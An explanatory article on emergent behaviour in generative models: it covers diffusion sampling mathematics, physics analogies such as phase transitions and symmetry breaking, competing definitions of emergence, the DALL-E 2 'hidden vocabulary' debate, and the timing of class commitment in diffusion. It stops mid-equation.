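# Emergent generative dynamics in large image, text and video models

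## How generative models work, and the physics terms used about them

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images, text, sound or video after training on a large collection of existing examples. Engineers choose the training method and the data, but they do not specify what the network will do in each case, and some regular behaviour appears that nobody designed. An image generator gradually turns random static into a clean picture, and the picture's subject or background colour often settles within a narrow stretch of that process. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) develops a theory of this pattern. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Google's video generator Veo 3 on pictures of 5×5 mazes. For 78 per cent of the mazes, at least one of ten generated videos traced a legal route, though nobody had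 trained the model for the task. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely to each other, most of the conversations drifted towards the same ending of mutual thanks, spiritual verse and near-silence.

Researchers describe much of this behaviour with terms from physics, such as attractor, phase transition and symmetry breaking. These terms have exact meanings, and how well they fit depends on how the models work.

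### Diffusion models

Most image and video generators are diffusion models, which make an image or video by removing noise from random static in many small steps. The method begins with the easy direction, which is ruining an image. Write the clean image as a long list of pixel values, x₀. The forward process mixes it with Gaussian noise ε, an independent random draw from a bell curve for every pixel:

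xₜ = αx₀ + σε

Here t measures how far the noising has progressed, α is the fraction of the image that remains, and σ is the strength of the noise. *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (Ambrogioni, 2026) uses a common version in which σ² = 1 − α² and α falls from 1 (the clean image) to nearly 0 (noise). The noising half of the method involves no learning.

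In the other half of the process, a network learns to remove the noise. A training program takes an image from the dataset, adds a random amount of noise and passes the result to the network, which predicts the clean image. (Many versions predict the noise instead; either can be found by subtracting the other from the noisy image.) The program then measures the squared difference between the prediction and the true image, and adjusts the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce that difference.

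What the network ends up estimating has a name. At any given noise level some noisy images are more probable than others, and the score is the direction in which a noisy image should move to become more probable. In symbols it is ∇ log pₜ(x), the gradient of the logarithm of the probability. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, explain the link to denoising through a result known as Tweedie's formula:

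x̂₀ = (xₜ + σ² · score) / α

where x̂₀ is the best estimate of the clean image given the noisy one. A network that can denoise therefore supplies the score as well. Nobody has to write down the probability of a photograph, which would be hopeless.

To generate, the sampler starts from pure static and runs the process backwards. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) reduces the reverse update to three ingredients: a rescaled copy of the current image, a push along the score, and some fresh noise. For a short step of length Δ, with β the rate at which the forward process adds noise at that point, the update is

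x_new = (1 + ½βΔ) · xₜ + βΔ · score + √(βΔ) · z

where z is a new random draw. Each such update is one denoising step. A deterministic variant leaves out the fresh noise and halves the push, so that the opening draw of static fixes the whole outcome. NVIDIA's *Generative AI Research Spotlight* gives a very plain version of it: keep 98 per cent of the current image, mix in 2 per cent of the denoised estimate, and repeat. Most earlier samplers called the network 250 to 1,000 times per image, and NVIDIA's improvements brought the number down to between 30 and 80. Models that learn to imitate a slower one can manage with a few calls, or even one.

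So far the process yields some plausible picture, though not necessarily the one a user asked for. Guidance, an adjustment during denoising that pushes the output closer to the prompt or class, deals with that. The usual form asks the network for two scores, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

guided score = score without prompt + ω · (score with prompt − score without prompt)

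One network can provide both scores, because the training program blanks out the prompt at random, typically one time in ten. The term in brackets points towards images that match the prompt better. With ω = 0 the sampler ignores the prompt, with ω = 1 it uses the prompted score unchanged, and with larger values it strengthens the prompt's influence. Lai and colleagues note that these larger values make images match the prompt more closely but typically vary less. When a generator returns much the same picture every time, the cause may be a high ω rather than anything it learned.

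### Why the running estimate looks blurred

A program can read off the estimate x̂₀ at every step. The early estimates are blurry because of the training objective. If several clean images could lie under the same noise, the answer with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is. NVIDIA says that the denoiser must output the "blurry average" of all the candidates, and that more elaborate training losses meant to produce sharper output do harm.

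A dataset of one-pixel images makes the point with numbers. Let black be −1 and white +1, equally common. The running estimate is then

x̂₀ = tanh(αx / σ²)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that climbs from −1 to +1. Take a noisy reading of x = 0.5. Under heavy noise, with α = 0.3, the estimate is 0.16, a mid-grey that occurs nowhere in the data; it stands for a 58 per cent chance of white and 42 per cent of black. Under light noise, with α = 0.9, the same reading gives 0.98, which is white for practical purposes. Real images behave in the same way across many thousands of pixels. While cats and dogs both remain possible, the estimate is a smear of the two, and any part of it that looks sharp is a part on which the remaining candidates agree.

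This also explains why sampling takes many steps. *The paradox of diffusion distillation* points out that one large step in the predicted direction from a very noisy image tends to produce a blurry image, because that direction leads to the average. A small step removes a little uncertainty, which shifts the average, and the next step follows the new direction.

### Text, one token at a time

Most chatbots work differently. An autoregressive model writes text one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a whole text is a product:

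p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the network to assign a high probability to the token that comes next in existing text. In generation, the sampler draws a token from the network's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

Temperature enters at the draw. For each token i in its vocabulary the network outputs a number zᵢ, and the sampler converts these numbers into probabilities:

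pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the model is choosing among only three tokens, with values z of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature T = 1, the first token has a 67 per cent chance of being chosen. Its chance rises to 87 per cent at T = 0.5 and falls to 51 per cent at T = 2. As T approaches zero, its chance approaches 100 per cent. The formula comes from statistical physics, where it gives the chance of finding a system in a state of a given energy. Here, −z replaces the energy.

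A diffusion sampler revises every pixel at every step, whereas an ordinary text sampler never changes a token it has drawn. *Blink of an eye* (2025) still covers both with one theory, treating diffusion and autoregression as instances of the same family of samplers.

### How far information travels inside a network

Each layer of a convolutional network computes a pixel's new value from a small patch around it, using the same weights everywhere in the image. Stacking layers widens the area that affects each pixel, but if that area is still smaller than the image, distant regions cannot influence each other within one pass.

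A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of text or patches of an image. Within a single layer, an operation called attention can pass information between any two tokens, however far apart they are. Text generators restrict attention so that each token receives information only from those before it.

A typical video diffusion model treats the clip as one block of pixels with time as an extra dimension, covers the block with noise, and updates all the frames at every denoising step. Because the network connects regions both within and across frames, the end of a clip can affect its beginning while both are being generated.

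### Three time scales and four points of design

Regular behaviour can arise on three time scales. The slowest is training, which takes weeks or months for a large model and is the only one of the three that has to change the weights. Within a single generation the weights stay frozen, and what changes is the noisy image or the text so far. In repeated generation the output returns as input, to the same model or to a copy, and the thing to watch is the material in circulation. (Some loops also retrain a model on its own output, in which case training becomes one step of the loop.)

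The scales depend on one another. Veo 3 draws its route through a maze while generating a single video, but whatever makes that possible formed during training. The chatbots' shared ending takes many turns to appear, but it also depends on the model. When Anthropic repeated the experiment across its models in 2026, the ending did not appear in those from the 4.5 generation onward.

Designers make choices at four points:

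- **The objective** is the quantity that training reduces, such as the squared error of a denoised image or the error in predicting the next token.
- **The architecture** settles which parts of an input can influence which others.
- **The data** determine what counts as probable. A denoiser trained on cats and dogs will find cats and dogs in the static.
- **Later tuning** adjusts a finished model, often with pairs of outputs of which people preferred one. Lai and colleagues describe one such method, direct preference optimisation, and its extension to diffusion models.

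People also choose the guidance weight, the temperature and the number of steps, but these settings apply during generation and don't change the model's weights.

A choice at one of these points can have unintended consequences. For instance, Ambrogioni shows mathematically that in a large image, a convolutional architecture forces the first patterns that grow out of the static to be waves extending across the picture. In a network without that constraint, the first patterns could instead grow towards individual training images.

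### A cooling magnet

Iron loses its magnetism above roughly 770 °C and can regain it on cooling. Each atom acts as a small magnet. The atoms tend to align with one another, and heat disrupts this alignment. In the simplest textbook account, the Curie–Weiss model, an atom can point only up or down, and it responds to the average direction of all the others. This average, m, is +1 when every atom points up, −1 when every atom points down, and 0 for an even mixture. Physicists call m the magnetisation. It is an order parameter, a single number that measures how organised the system is.

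Measure the temperature T so that its critical value is 1. Atoms that feel an average of m respond with an average of tanh(m/T), and the metal is in balance when the two agree:

m = tanh(m/T)

Any m that satisfies the equation is a fixed point, a state that reproduces itself. The disordered state m = 0 is always a fixed point, but T determines whether it is stable, meaning that small disturbances die away. At T = 2, putting a disturbance of 0.01 into the right-hand side gives 0.005, and putting that back in gives 0.0025, so the fixed point is stable. At T = 0.5, the same disturbance grows to 0.02, then 0.04, and keeps growing until it levels off at 0.96. Zero is still a fixed point at this value of T, but an unstable one, like a pencil balanced on its tip. The states +0.96 and −0.96 are attractors, which the process approaches from many different starting points. Every positive starting value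 leads to +0.96.

The change at T = 1, the critical temperature, is a phase transition, an abrupt change in a system's overall organisation as one condition changes gradually. Above the critical temperature, the only solution is m = 0. One per cent below it, the metal already settles at m = ±0.17. It settles at ±0.53 when T is ten per cent below the critical temperature, and at ±0.96 when T is half the critical temperature.

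The equation favours neither up nor down, since it holds equally well with −m in place of m. Each block of iron nevertheless ends up pointing one way. This is symmetry breaking, in which a system that favoured no outcome settles on one of several equivalent outcomes. A tiny fluctuation near the critical temperature sets the direction, and the instability then amplifies it. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) points out that the symmetry survives only across many such systems. If a thousand blocks are cooled, about half will point each way.

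Raya and Ambrogioni carried the idea over to diffusion models, and the one-pixel dataset shows why it fits. Suppose the forward process adds noise without shrinking the image, so that α stays at 1. The score is zero wherever the noisy pixel equals its own running estimate, that is, where

x = tanh(x/σ²)

which is the magnet's equation with the noise variance σ² in place of the temperature. When the sampler lowers the noise past σ² = 1, mid-grey stops being stable and the pixel heads for black or white.

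*The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (Ambrogioni, 2023) develops this correspondence in detail and sets out its limits. A diffusion model has no true temperature, only a noise level that plays a similar role. Atoms in iron act on one another, whereas the feedback in the diffusion equation runs between the noisy state and its own average. Ambrogioni pictures this feedback as an interaction among infinitely many copies of the whole system, not among its pixels. The noise also falls on a fixed schedule, whether or not the image has had time to settle, so the process is more like a metal cooling too fast to stay in equilibrium. Unlike the noise level, a text sampler's temperature normally stays the same from the first token to the last, so it doesn't correspond to cooling.

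## What counts as emergent, self-organising or unplanned

AI research has no agreed test for whether a behaviour is emergent, self-organising or unplanned. Physicists, by contrast, can say exactly when a magnet has become ordered, because its magnetisation is then no longer zero. In AI research, the word "emergent" alone has at least four meanings, and a behaviour can fit one but not another.

### Four meanings of emergence

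Under the best-known definition, which Jason Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022, an ability is emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. A standard example is three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion weights scored 1 per cent and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent. Critics attribute some such jumps to how the tests are scored.

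Other researchers call an ability emergent if nobody trained the model for it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) lists numerical understanding, analogy and legal reasoning among the abilities called emergent for this reason. Veo 3's ability to find routes through mazes also counts, whether or not smaller video models can do the same. But "trained for" is ambiguous. If a language model's training text contains thousands of worked sums, predicting the next token well includes doing sums, so the model was arguably trained to do them.

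In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a third meaning, which he called weak emergence. A large-scale state is weakly emergent if it follows from the small-scale rules but can be derived only by working through them step by step, as a simulation does. A common example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The rules are simple, but there is no general shortcut for predicting whether a starting pattern will die out. Nearly everything a neural network produces seems to meet this definition. The arithmetic of each denoising step is fully known, but nobody can predict what picture a given draw of static will become without running the sampler. This is equally true of intended results, such as a picture of a dog made from the prompt "dog". The textbook version of the cooling magnet doesn't meet the definition, because m =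 tanh(m/T) gives the answer without a simulation.

In complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, the magnet is a model case of emergence because a new, simpler description can predict its behaviour without reference to its parts. Similarly, fluid dynamics uses bulk quantities such as mass and pressure to predict how water flows, without the positions of individual molecules. Krakauer and colleagues take this kind of description as the minimum for any claim of emergence, and do not require surprise or suddenness. By their standard, a leap in a test score is not yet evidence of emergence, because it does not show whether the network has reorganised in a way that a shorter description could capture.

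### Five conditions and two sources of order

Krakauer and colleagues name five conditions, and hold that the term typically applies when at least some of them are met:

1. **Scaling.** Adding more generic components produces a new internal organisation, which permits a simpler description.
2. **Criticality.** The system changes rapidly or abruptly, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation permits a new description.
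3. **Compression.** The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. **Novel bases.** The system finds a small internal "alphabet" of components from which it can encode the regularities in its data.
5. **Generalisation.** Capabilities that arose from one task serve for different ones.

The one-pixel diffusion model meets the second condition because a one-line equation describes its abrupt change. Large language models fit less well. Temperature is a single quantity, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines billions of interdependent weights with a huge body of interdependent text. Nor has anyone shown that such a model has distinct phases. Krakauer and colleagues also reject one popular candidate, double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network grows, because ordinary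 linear regression can do the same. They consider unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on a convolutional network more promising. In that network, the peak of the error curve coincides with a change in the statistical structure of the weights.

Their example of compression is a transformer that received only lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. This did not result from making the model larger, so it would not be emergent in Wei's sense. It may be emergent in the complexity sense. However, a later study described the supposed board model as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the network relies on it to choose moves.

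The five conditions are based on a distinction about where order comes from. A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed. This results from the way large numbers of silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and nobody designed, trained or selected the atoms for it. Krakauer and colleagues use the term "knowledge-out" for such cases, in which simple parts following simple rules generate complex structure. Organisms, brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which extract structured information from a complex environment that existed before them.

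Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence. Each bird in a flock keeps some distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays near them, and the flock as a whole steers around obstacles. But a claim of emergence needs more support for these systems than for quartz. Atoms of the same kind are alike, so any large-scale pattern they form arises without anything adjusting them individually. Training does adjust every weight in a network individually, and a property that training has in effect programmed in can hardly be called emergent. Krakauer and colleagues therefore ask for both a large-scale property and the local mechanism that produces it, rather than outward behaviour alone.

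Image generators seem to mix the two kinds. The waves that Ambrogioni derives for convolutional networks depend on the network applying the same weights to every patch of the image, which is similar to identical atoms following identical rules. The training photographs determine what the waves turn into, such as a cat or a coastline.

### Self-organisation

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby coined the term "self-organising system" in 1947. According to *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019), he wanted to show that a strictly deterministic machine could still change its own organisation. Ashby later argued that if a fixed rule governs how a machine changes, the rule itself has not changed, so the change must come from a second machine coupled to the first, and the "self" has to include both.

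The physicist Hermann Haken, whose main example was the laser, defined a system as self-organising if it acquires a structure without specific interference from outside. Outside influence is allowed, provided that it does not impose the pattern. For example, a pan of oil heated evenly from below can form a honeycomb of rolling cells, even though the heat has no honeycomb pattern.

A measurable version came from the statistician Cosma Shalizi. Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger, in *Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors*, complain of an "I know it when I see it" standard and propose to track statistical complexity, the amount of information about a system that one needs in order to predict it as well as possible. Pure static scores zero, since nothing in its past helps. A blank screen also scores zero, because it never does anything that needs predicting. Systems with intricate,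 persistent structure score high. In *Quantifying Self-Organization in Cyclic Cellular Automata* the definition has two parts. Writing C for statistical complexity, a system has organised itself between times t₁ and t₂ if

C(t₁) < C(t₂)

and if outside intervention does not account for all of the increase.

The second part is hard to apply to neural networks. In an isolated system any increase is self-organisation, but a system that receives structured input may just be absorbing the structure. *Quantifying Self-Organization in Cyclic Cellular Automata* acknowledges that there is no obvious way to divide the increase between the input and the system's own dynamics. A network in training receives almost nothing except structured input. Nobody sets its weights by hand, and they settle into an arrangement through their effects on one another. But every adjustment carries information from a particular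 photograph or sentence, which looks like specific interference by Haken's test.

Whether a single generation counts as self-organised depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the system is the network and the noisy image together, the only inputs are random static and any prompt. The static contains no pattern, so the picture counts as self-organised. If the system is the image alone, a network full of information about photographs changes each pixel at each step. That is highly specific interference from outside, so the picture does not count as self-organised. Ashby's coupled machines raise the same difficulty.

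Two chatbots in conversation are closer to an isolated system, since nothing enters after the opening message. But their conversation ended in near-silence, which takes very little information to predict. The ending may well be an attractor, but statistical complexity could still fall in the last stage of the approach to it, whereas Shalizi's definition of self-organisation requires it to rise.

Self-organised order can also be planned. Researchers in guided self-organisation, a field described in *Self-Organization and Artificial Life*, look for ways to design a system's dynamics so that it reaches particular attractors.

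### Cataloguing what models do

One response is to catalogue what generative models do before trying to explain it. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, argue that researchers lack an adequate catalogue, and that trying to explain the models without one is like doing organic chemistry with no knowledge of biology. They imagine a "Newformer", a new kind of network that beats every transformer on most benchmarks, shares none of the transformer's parts and costs too much to train again. Methods built around attention would be useless on it, but researchers could immediately test it for known behaviours, such as repeating phrases too often or copying names from its input.

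Copying is their running example. Engineers once added a special mechanism to text-summarising networks so that they could copy unfamiliar names from an article. The transformer's designers let each token draw on all the earlier ones for efficiency, and copying appeared as a side effect. Once researchers noticed the behaviour, they knew what to look for inside the model and found attention components that carry it out. Benchmarks are poorly suited to such discoveries because they measure how well a model does tasks somebody has already thought of.

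Holtzman and colleagues define a behaviour formally. A model M takes an input X and some randomness R, and returns an output. A behaviour B is a rule that looks only at the input and forecasts some feature of the output, such as whether an image will contain a dog. Its explanatory value is the mutual information

I(M; B) = H(M) − H(M | B)

where H(M) measures the uncertainty about the output, and H(M | B) the uncertainty that remains once the rule has given its forecast. Suppose half of all images contain a dog. A rule that always forecasts this correctly removes one bit of uncertainty per image, the amount in one toss of a fair coin. A rule that is right nine times in ten, whichever way it forecasts, removes about half a bit. A perfect copy of a deterministic model would remove all the uncertainty and explain nothing, so Holtzman and colleagues also penalise rules for their length. They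 want the shortest rule that forecasts the most.

Krakauer and colleagues also value short predictive descriptions, but they look for them inside the network. Holtzman and colleagues accept a description of the outputs, at least to begin with. They call a behaviour emergent when it is hard to predict from the workings of the parts, which is a looser version of Bedau's definition. When outsiders can reach a commercial model only through a web service, they can study only its outputs.

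### Five questions

The disagreements among these authors suggest five questions an experimenter can ask about any claim of unplanned behaviour, though none of them provides a checklist.

1. Unplanned relative to which design choice? The objective, the architecture, the data and the later tuning can each produce a behaviour that the other three do not explain.
2. Does it repeat, both across random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a model's random draws) and across models?
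3. Does it survive a change of measure?
4. Does a simpler description predict it, including in cases that nobody had tried when they wrote the description?
5. Does intervening at the point identified as the cause change the result?

An episode from 2022 shows how much the answers can differ for one claim.

### The "hidden vocabulary" of DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 diffusion model for generating images, often put garbled text in its pictures. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, reported that this text had meaning. They asked for "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", then used the nonsense words in the resulting image as prompts. "Vicootes" produced images of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. A longer string, beginning "Contarra ccetnxniams", produced bugs or pests in about half of the images and mostly other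 animals in the rest. Joining the bird and bug strings with the word "eating" produced some images of birds eating bugs. A prompt for two whales talking about food produced a caption that, when typed back in, produced images of seafood.

That is two claims. The first is that certain nonsense strings reliably produce certain images. The second, which is much stronger, is that the text in DALL-E 2's images is made of such strings and fits the scene it appears in.

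A control experiment separates the two. The AI Weirdness blog post *Reading tea leaves* describes an informal retest that included "wltlttf", a string left over from an old program for naming paint colours, which also produced a crisp, recognisable set of images. Consistent pictures are therefore no evidence that a string came from a vocabulary. The AI researcher Joscha Bach (2022) made the same argument on the day the claim appeared. He said that the strings differ every time, and that even a random string can point to a consistent region of the embedding space, the numerical map on which a model places similar texts and images near one another. A proper test of the stronger claim would count how often writing from vegetable pictures leads back to vegetables, and compare that with writing from pictures of other things. Neither Daras and Dimakis nor these critics reported such a count. In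 the blog's own trials, nonsense from a picture of tea leaves led to tea on one attempt and to energy drinks on another.

DALL-E 2's design made some response to gibberish inevitable. The researcher Aaron Snoswell points out in ScienceAlert (2022) that the model had no way to reject a prompt as meaningless, so every string yielded an image. The model also split prompts into tokens, which broke invented words into fragments that occur in real ones. "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the Latin name for the swift family, and the training data from the web contained many non-English words. The training objective did not call for a private vocabulary, but the tokens and the data together could lead the model to treat some nonsense words as bird names.

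Some strings work more reliably than others. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" was robust and "Contarra" half as robust. Daras and Dimakis say that finding other reliable strings took a lot of experimentation, so the published ones are a selection. They left open whether Google's rival generator, Imagen, had anything similar. They could only send prompts to DALL-E 2 through OpenAI's service, and Holtzman and colleagues warn that a company can change the model behind such a service without notice, so that nobody can repeat the experiment exactly.

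The results also depended heavily on how people judged a match. Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand* quotes the researcher Benjamin Hilton, who added "3D render" to the bug prompt and got sea creatures and rocks. When Daras and Dimakis varied the style around the bird phrase, they sometimes got flying insects, and described what persisted as "something that flies". The phrase passes if anything that flies counts as a match, but sometimes fails if only birds count. Broad categories make it easier to find a match. Several of the blog's strings led to food in bowls, which one could score as breakfast cereal or as nothing in particular.

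A later paper, *Kiki or Bouba?* (Alper and Averbuch-Elor, 2023), gives a sturdier result. It tests whether image models reproduce the human tendency to match names like "kiki" to spiky shapes and "bouba" to round ones. The experiment used 648 nonsense words, built by rule rather than chosen as striking examples. Half used letters with sharp associations (as in "kitaki") and half used letters with round ones ("bodubo"). Each word was scored for how sharp or round it came out. In the open image generator Stable Diffusion, a randomly chosen sharp word outscored a randomly chosen round one 74 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. In CLIP, a model that matches images to text, it did so 77 per cent of the time. Other architectures gave consistent results. The effect is modest, but it shows that nonsense words carry some visual meaning across models, by a measure fixed without reference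 to particular pictures. People who tried to match the generated images to pairs of such words were right only 55 per cent of the time, though they reached 73 per cent for "kiki" and "bouba" themselves.

One short description of DALL-E 2's behaviour was that it had a vocabulary, and a rival one was that it responded to fragments of words. Strings in a vocabulary should keep their meaning in new sentences, which happened for some images but not others. If DALL-E 2 was responding to fragments, anyone should be able to invent a word for a chosen subject. The researcher Rapha Gontijo Lopes tested this, according to Snoswell's article, by combining the names of two groups of fish, Actinopterygii and Placodermi, into "placoactin knunfidg". DALL-E 2 consistently drew fish. This was a single trial, but it confirmed a prediction about a string that nobody had found in a picture. Fragments do not explain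 everything, since Snoswell notes that deleting single characters changed the images in very specific ways. The fragment account can at least be refuted, whereas Holtzman and colleagues observe that the vocabulary hypothesis is hard to reject from first principles. When a string fails, the reason may only be that someone has translated it wrongly.

Daras and Dimakis conjectured that the vector for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" lay close to the vector for "bird" in DALL-E 2, but they could not move it to see whether the birds went away, because nobody outside OpenAI could alter the model's internal vectors. Outsiders can do this with Stable Diffusion. In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) mixed the embeddings of 1,000 random pairs of nouns in varying proportions and generated ten images from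 each mixture. They counted a noun as present if an automatic classifier detected it in at least two of the ten. The first noun was present in 15 per cent of cases when it made up 10 per cent of the mixture, in 95 per cent at an even mixture, and in all cases from 70 per cent upwards. At the even mixture, 62 per cent of pairs gave at least two images that contained both nouns, such as a calf in a cave or a spider in armour. The threshold is lenient, and these were real nouns in a different model. Still, changing the embedding did change the pictures, which is consistent with the fragment explanation that the cause lies in the embedding.

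## How a diffusion model commits to one image

A diffusion model starts each run from random noise that favours no particular image and ends with a single image. A dataset of one-pixel images, black at −1 and white at +1, is simple enough to show at what point in a run the model commits to one image. In real images, pixels depend on one another, which mainly affects when the model commits. The network may also restrict which pixels can interact, which affects what the earliest patterns look like.

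### One pixel with two possible values

Take the forward process with σ² = 1 − α², in which the signal shrinks as the noise grows. The score of a noisy pixel x is then

score = −x/σ² + (α/σ²) · tanh(αx/σ²)

The first term pulls the pixel towards mid-grey, and the second pushes it towards whichever value it already leans to. Each denoising step also enlarges the pixel's value slightly, which adds ½x. The three effects together make up the reverse drift, the average movement of the pixel per unit of denoising. Near mid-grey, tanh(z) is close to z − z³/3, so

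drift ≈ −r·x − u·x³

with r = −½ + 1/σ² − α²/σ⁴ and u = α⁴/(3σ⁸).

Under heavy noise r is positive (0.44 at σ² = 0.8), and a small departure from mid-grey dies away. Once r is negative, a departure grows until the cubic term stops it at x = ±√(−r/u). One stable resting point has become two, as in the cooling magnet. Mathematicians call this a pitchfork bifurcation, after the shape of its diagram.

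To find where it happens, set r = 0, replace α² with 1 − σ² and clear the fractions:

σ⁴ − 4σ² + 2 = 0

The solution below 1 is σ² = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586. At a constant noise rate of 1, α² = e^(−t), so the change occurs at t ≈ 0.88. Raya and Ambrogioni give the same point as α ≈ 0.6436. A little further into denoising, at σ² = 0.55, the two resting points are at ±0.48 according to the cubic formula and ±0.52 according to the full equation.

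In the earlier version of this example, where the signal does not shrink, mid-grey lost its stability when noise and signal had equal variance. Here it loses stability sooner, while the noise variance is still 1.41 times the signal's, because the ½x term pushes outwards. Other definitions of the moment give other numbers. For example, a histogram of many noisy pixels keeps a single hump until σ² = 0.5, or t ≈ 0.69. The pixel's final colour is also not yet settled when r changes sign. If a sampler copies the pixel at that point and finishes the two copies with separate noise, they end up the same colour about 72 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) makes the same distinction for general data, between the time at which a given run becomes committed to a class and the time at which new peaks appear in the distribution.

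### Pixels that always agree

Now suppose that n neighbouring pixels are always all black or all white. When the network adds up their noisy values, the noise partly cancels and the signal does not. The last term of r becomes nα²/σ⁴, and the condition for the change is

σ⁴ − 2(n + 1)σ² + 2n = 0

with the solution σ² = n + 1 − √(n² + 1). A patch of 5×5 pixels has n = 25, which gives σ² ≈ 0.980 and t ≈ 3.91. Denoising runs from large t to small, so the patch commits much earlier than the single pixel, at a stage when the signal supplies only 2 per cent of each pixel's variance. Each doubling of n moves the change earlier by about 0.69. Features that many pixels share should therefore settle before fine detail does. No designer has to specify that order, since it follows from averaging.

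### Skipping the early steps

If mid-grey is stable at first, early fluctuations die away, and a sampler could skip the steps that produce them. Raya and Ambrogioni tested this with diffusion models trained on five image datasets, including handwritten digits, small photographs of objects and celebrity faces. A full run took 1,000 steps. They started at various later points instead, in some cases with only 50 steps left, and gave the network pure static, which is strictly the wrong input at those points. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; a lower FID is better. As they moved the start later, FID stayed almost constant or improved up to a threshold, then worsened sharply.

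The flat part of the curve is weak evidence for an instability. Heavily noised photographs are statistically close to Gaussian static whether or not any resting point loses its stability, so replacing them with static should do little harm in either case. The threshold is stronger evidence, but Raya and Ambrogioni located it at the maximum of the curve's second derivative, and a gradual decline would also have such a maximum. They also measured the potential, the landscape whose slope gives the drift, along paths between pairs of generated images. It had one valley at high noise and two at lower noise, as the theory predicts, but these splits came significantly later than the FID threshold. Raya and Ambrogioni infer that a real dataset has several symmetry breakings, an early one that reshapes the whole distribution and later ones that separate individual images.

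Raya and Ambrogioni used the idea to improve samplers that take very few steps. They started these samplers late, from random draws with the same mean and covariance as noised training images. With five steps on 32×32 faces, FID fell from 40.9 to 14.8. With ten steps of another sampler on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it fell only from 28.3 to 27.9. They chose each starting time by trial, because the theory gives an exact time only for toy datasets. An ordinary five-step sampler also produced too many faces that an automatic classifier labelled white, and the late start restored some of the variety. That fits the theory, in which small random differences near the instability grow into large differences between images.

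### The speciation time

*Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula for the time of commitment when the data has two distinct classes. The paper calls this commitment speciation, by analogy with evolution. The formula uses the covariance matrix of the training images, which records how each pair of pixels varies together. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, Λ, is the variance along the direction in which the images differ most. If the classes are very different, this direction separates them.

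On their clock the signal shrinks as e^(−t), so after a time t the spread between the classes is Λe^(−2t), while the noise has variance 1 − e^(−2t). The classes blur together when the two are of similar size. For large Λ the noise variance is by then close to 1, which gives

Λ · e^(−2t_S) = 1, or t_S = ½ ln Λ

Only the data enter this formula. The network does not, because Biroli and colleagues assume that it has learned the score exactly. (Under that assumption their theory also has a later transition, in which the image collapses onto a single training example.)

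The patch of 25 agreeing pixels has Λ = 25, so t_S is 1.61. On the time scale of the previous sections, where every time is twice as long, t_S is 3.22, compared with 3.91 for the change of sign in r. Biroli and colleagues say that the 1 on the right-hand side is a convention, and that another number of that order would work as well when Λ is large.

Biroli and colleagues tested the formula for t_S by copying the noisy image partway through generation, finishing both copies with separate noise, and having a classifier check whether the two results were in the same class. The models had trained on pairs of classes, such as pandas and seashores, from five datasets. Predicted values of t_S ranged from 0.56 for 16×16 ImageNet pictures to 2.05 for the much larger LSUN pictures. In every dataset, the two results matched 50 per cent of the time when the image was copied well before the predicted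 time, and nearly 100 per cent of the time when it was copied well after. When the researchers divided the copying times by each dataset's t_S, the five curves of agreement looked very similar.

The curves change gradually, as the theory predicts for images of this size. In the solvable case of two Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, t_S grows slowly, as ½ ln d, while the change always lasts about 1 unit of time, so it becomes sharp relative to t_S only as d goes to infinity. In the five datasets, t_S is at most 2.05, and the duration of the change is a large fraction of that. The term "phase transition" fits the theory's infinite-dimensional limit better than it fits these datasets.

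Later work loosens the assumptions. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a more general criterion, under which speciation occurs when the average evidence for an image's class becomes comparable to the random variation in that evidence. The criterion also covers classes that do not lie along one dominant direction. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same sequence of stages in models whose data take discrete values, such as on and off, rather than continuous ones, such as brightness.

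### When the classes are not mirror images

Black and white pixels are exact opposites, but horses and trucks are not. Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, scores each noisy image by a number m, which is near +1 for one class and near −1 for the other. Near the split, the slope of the log-distribution of m is roughly

h + a·m − b·m³

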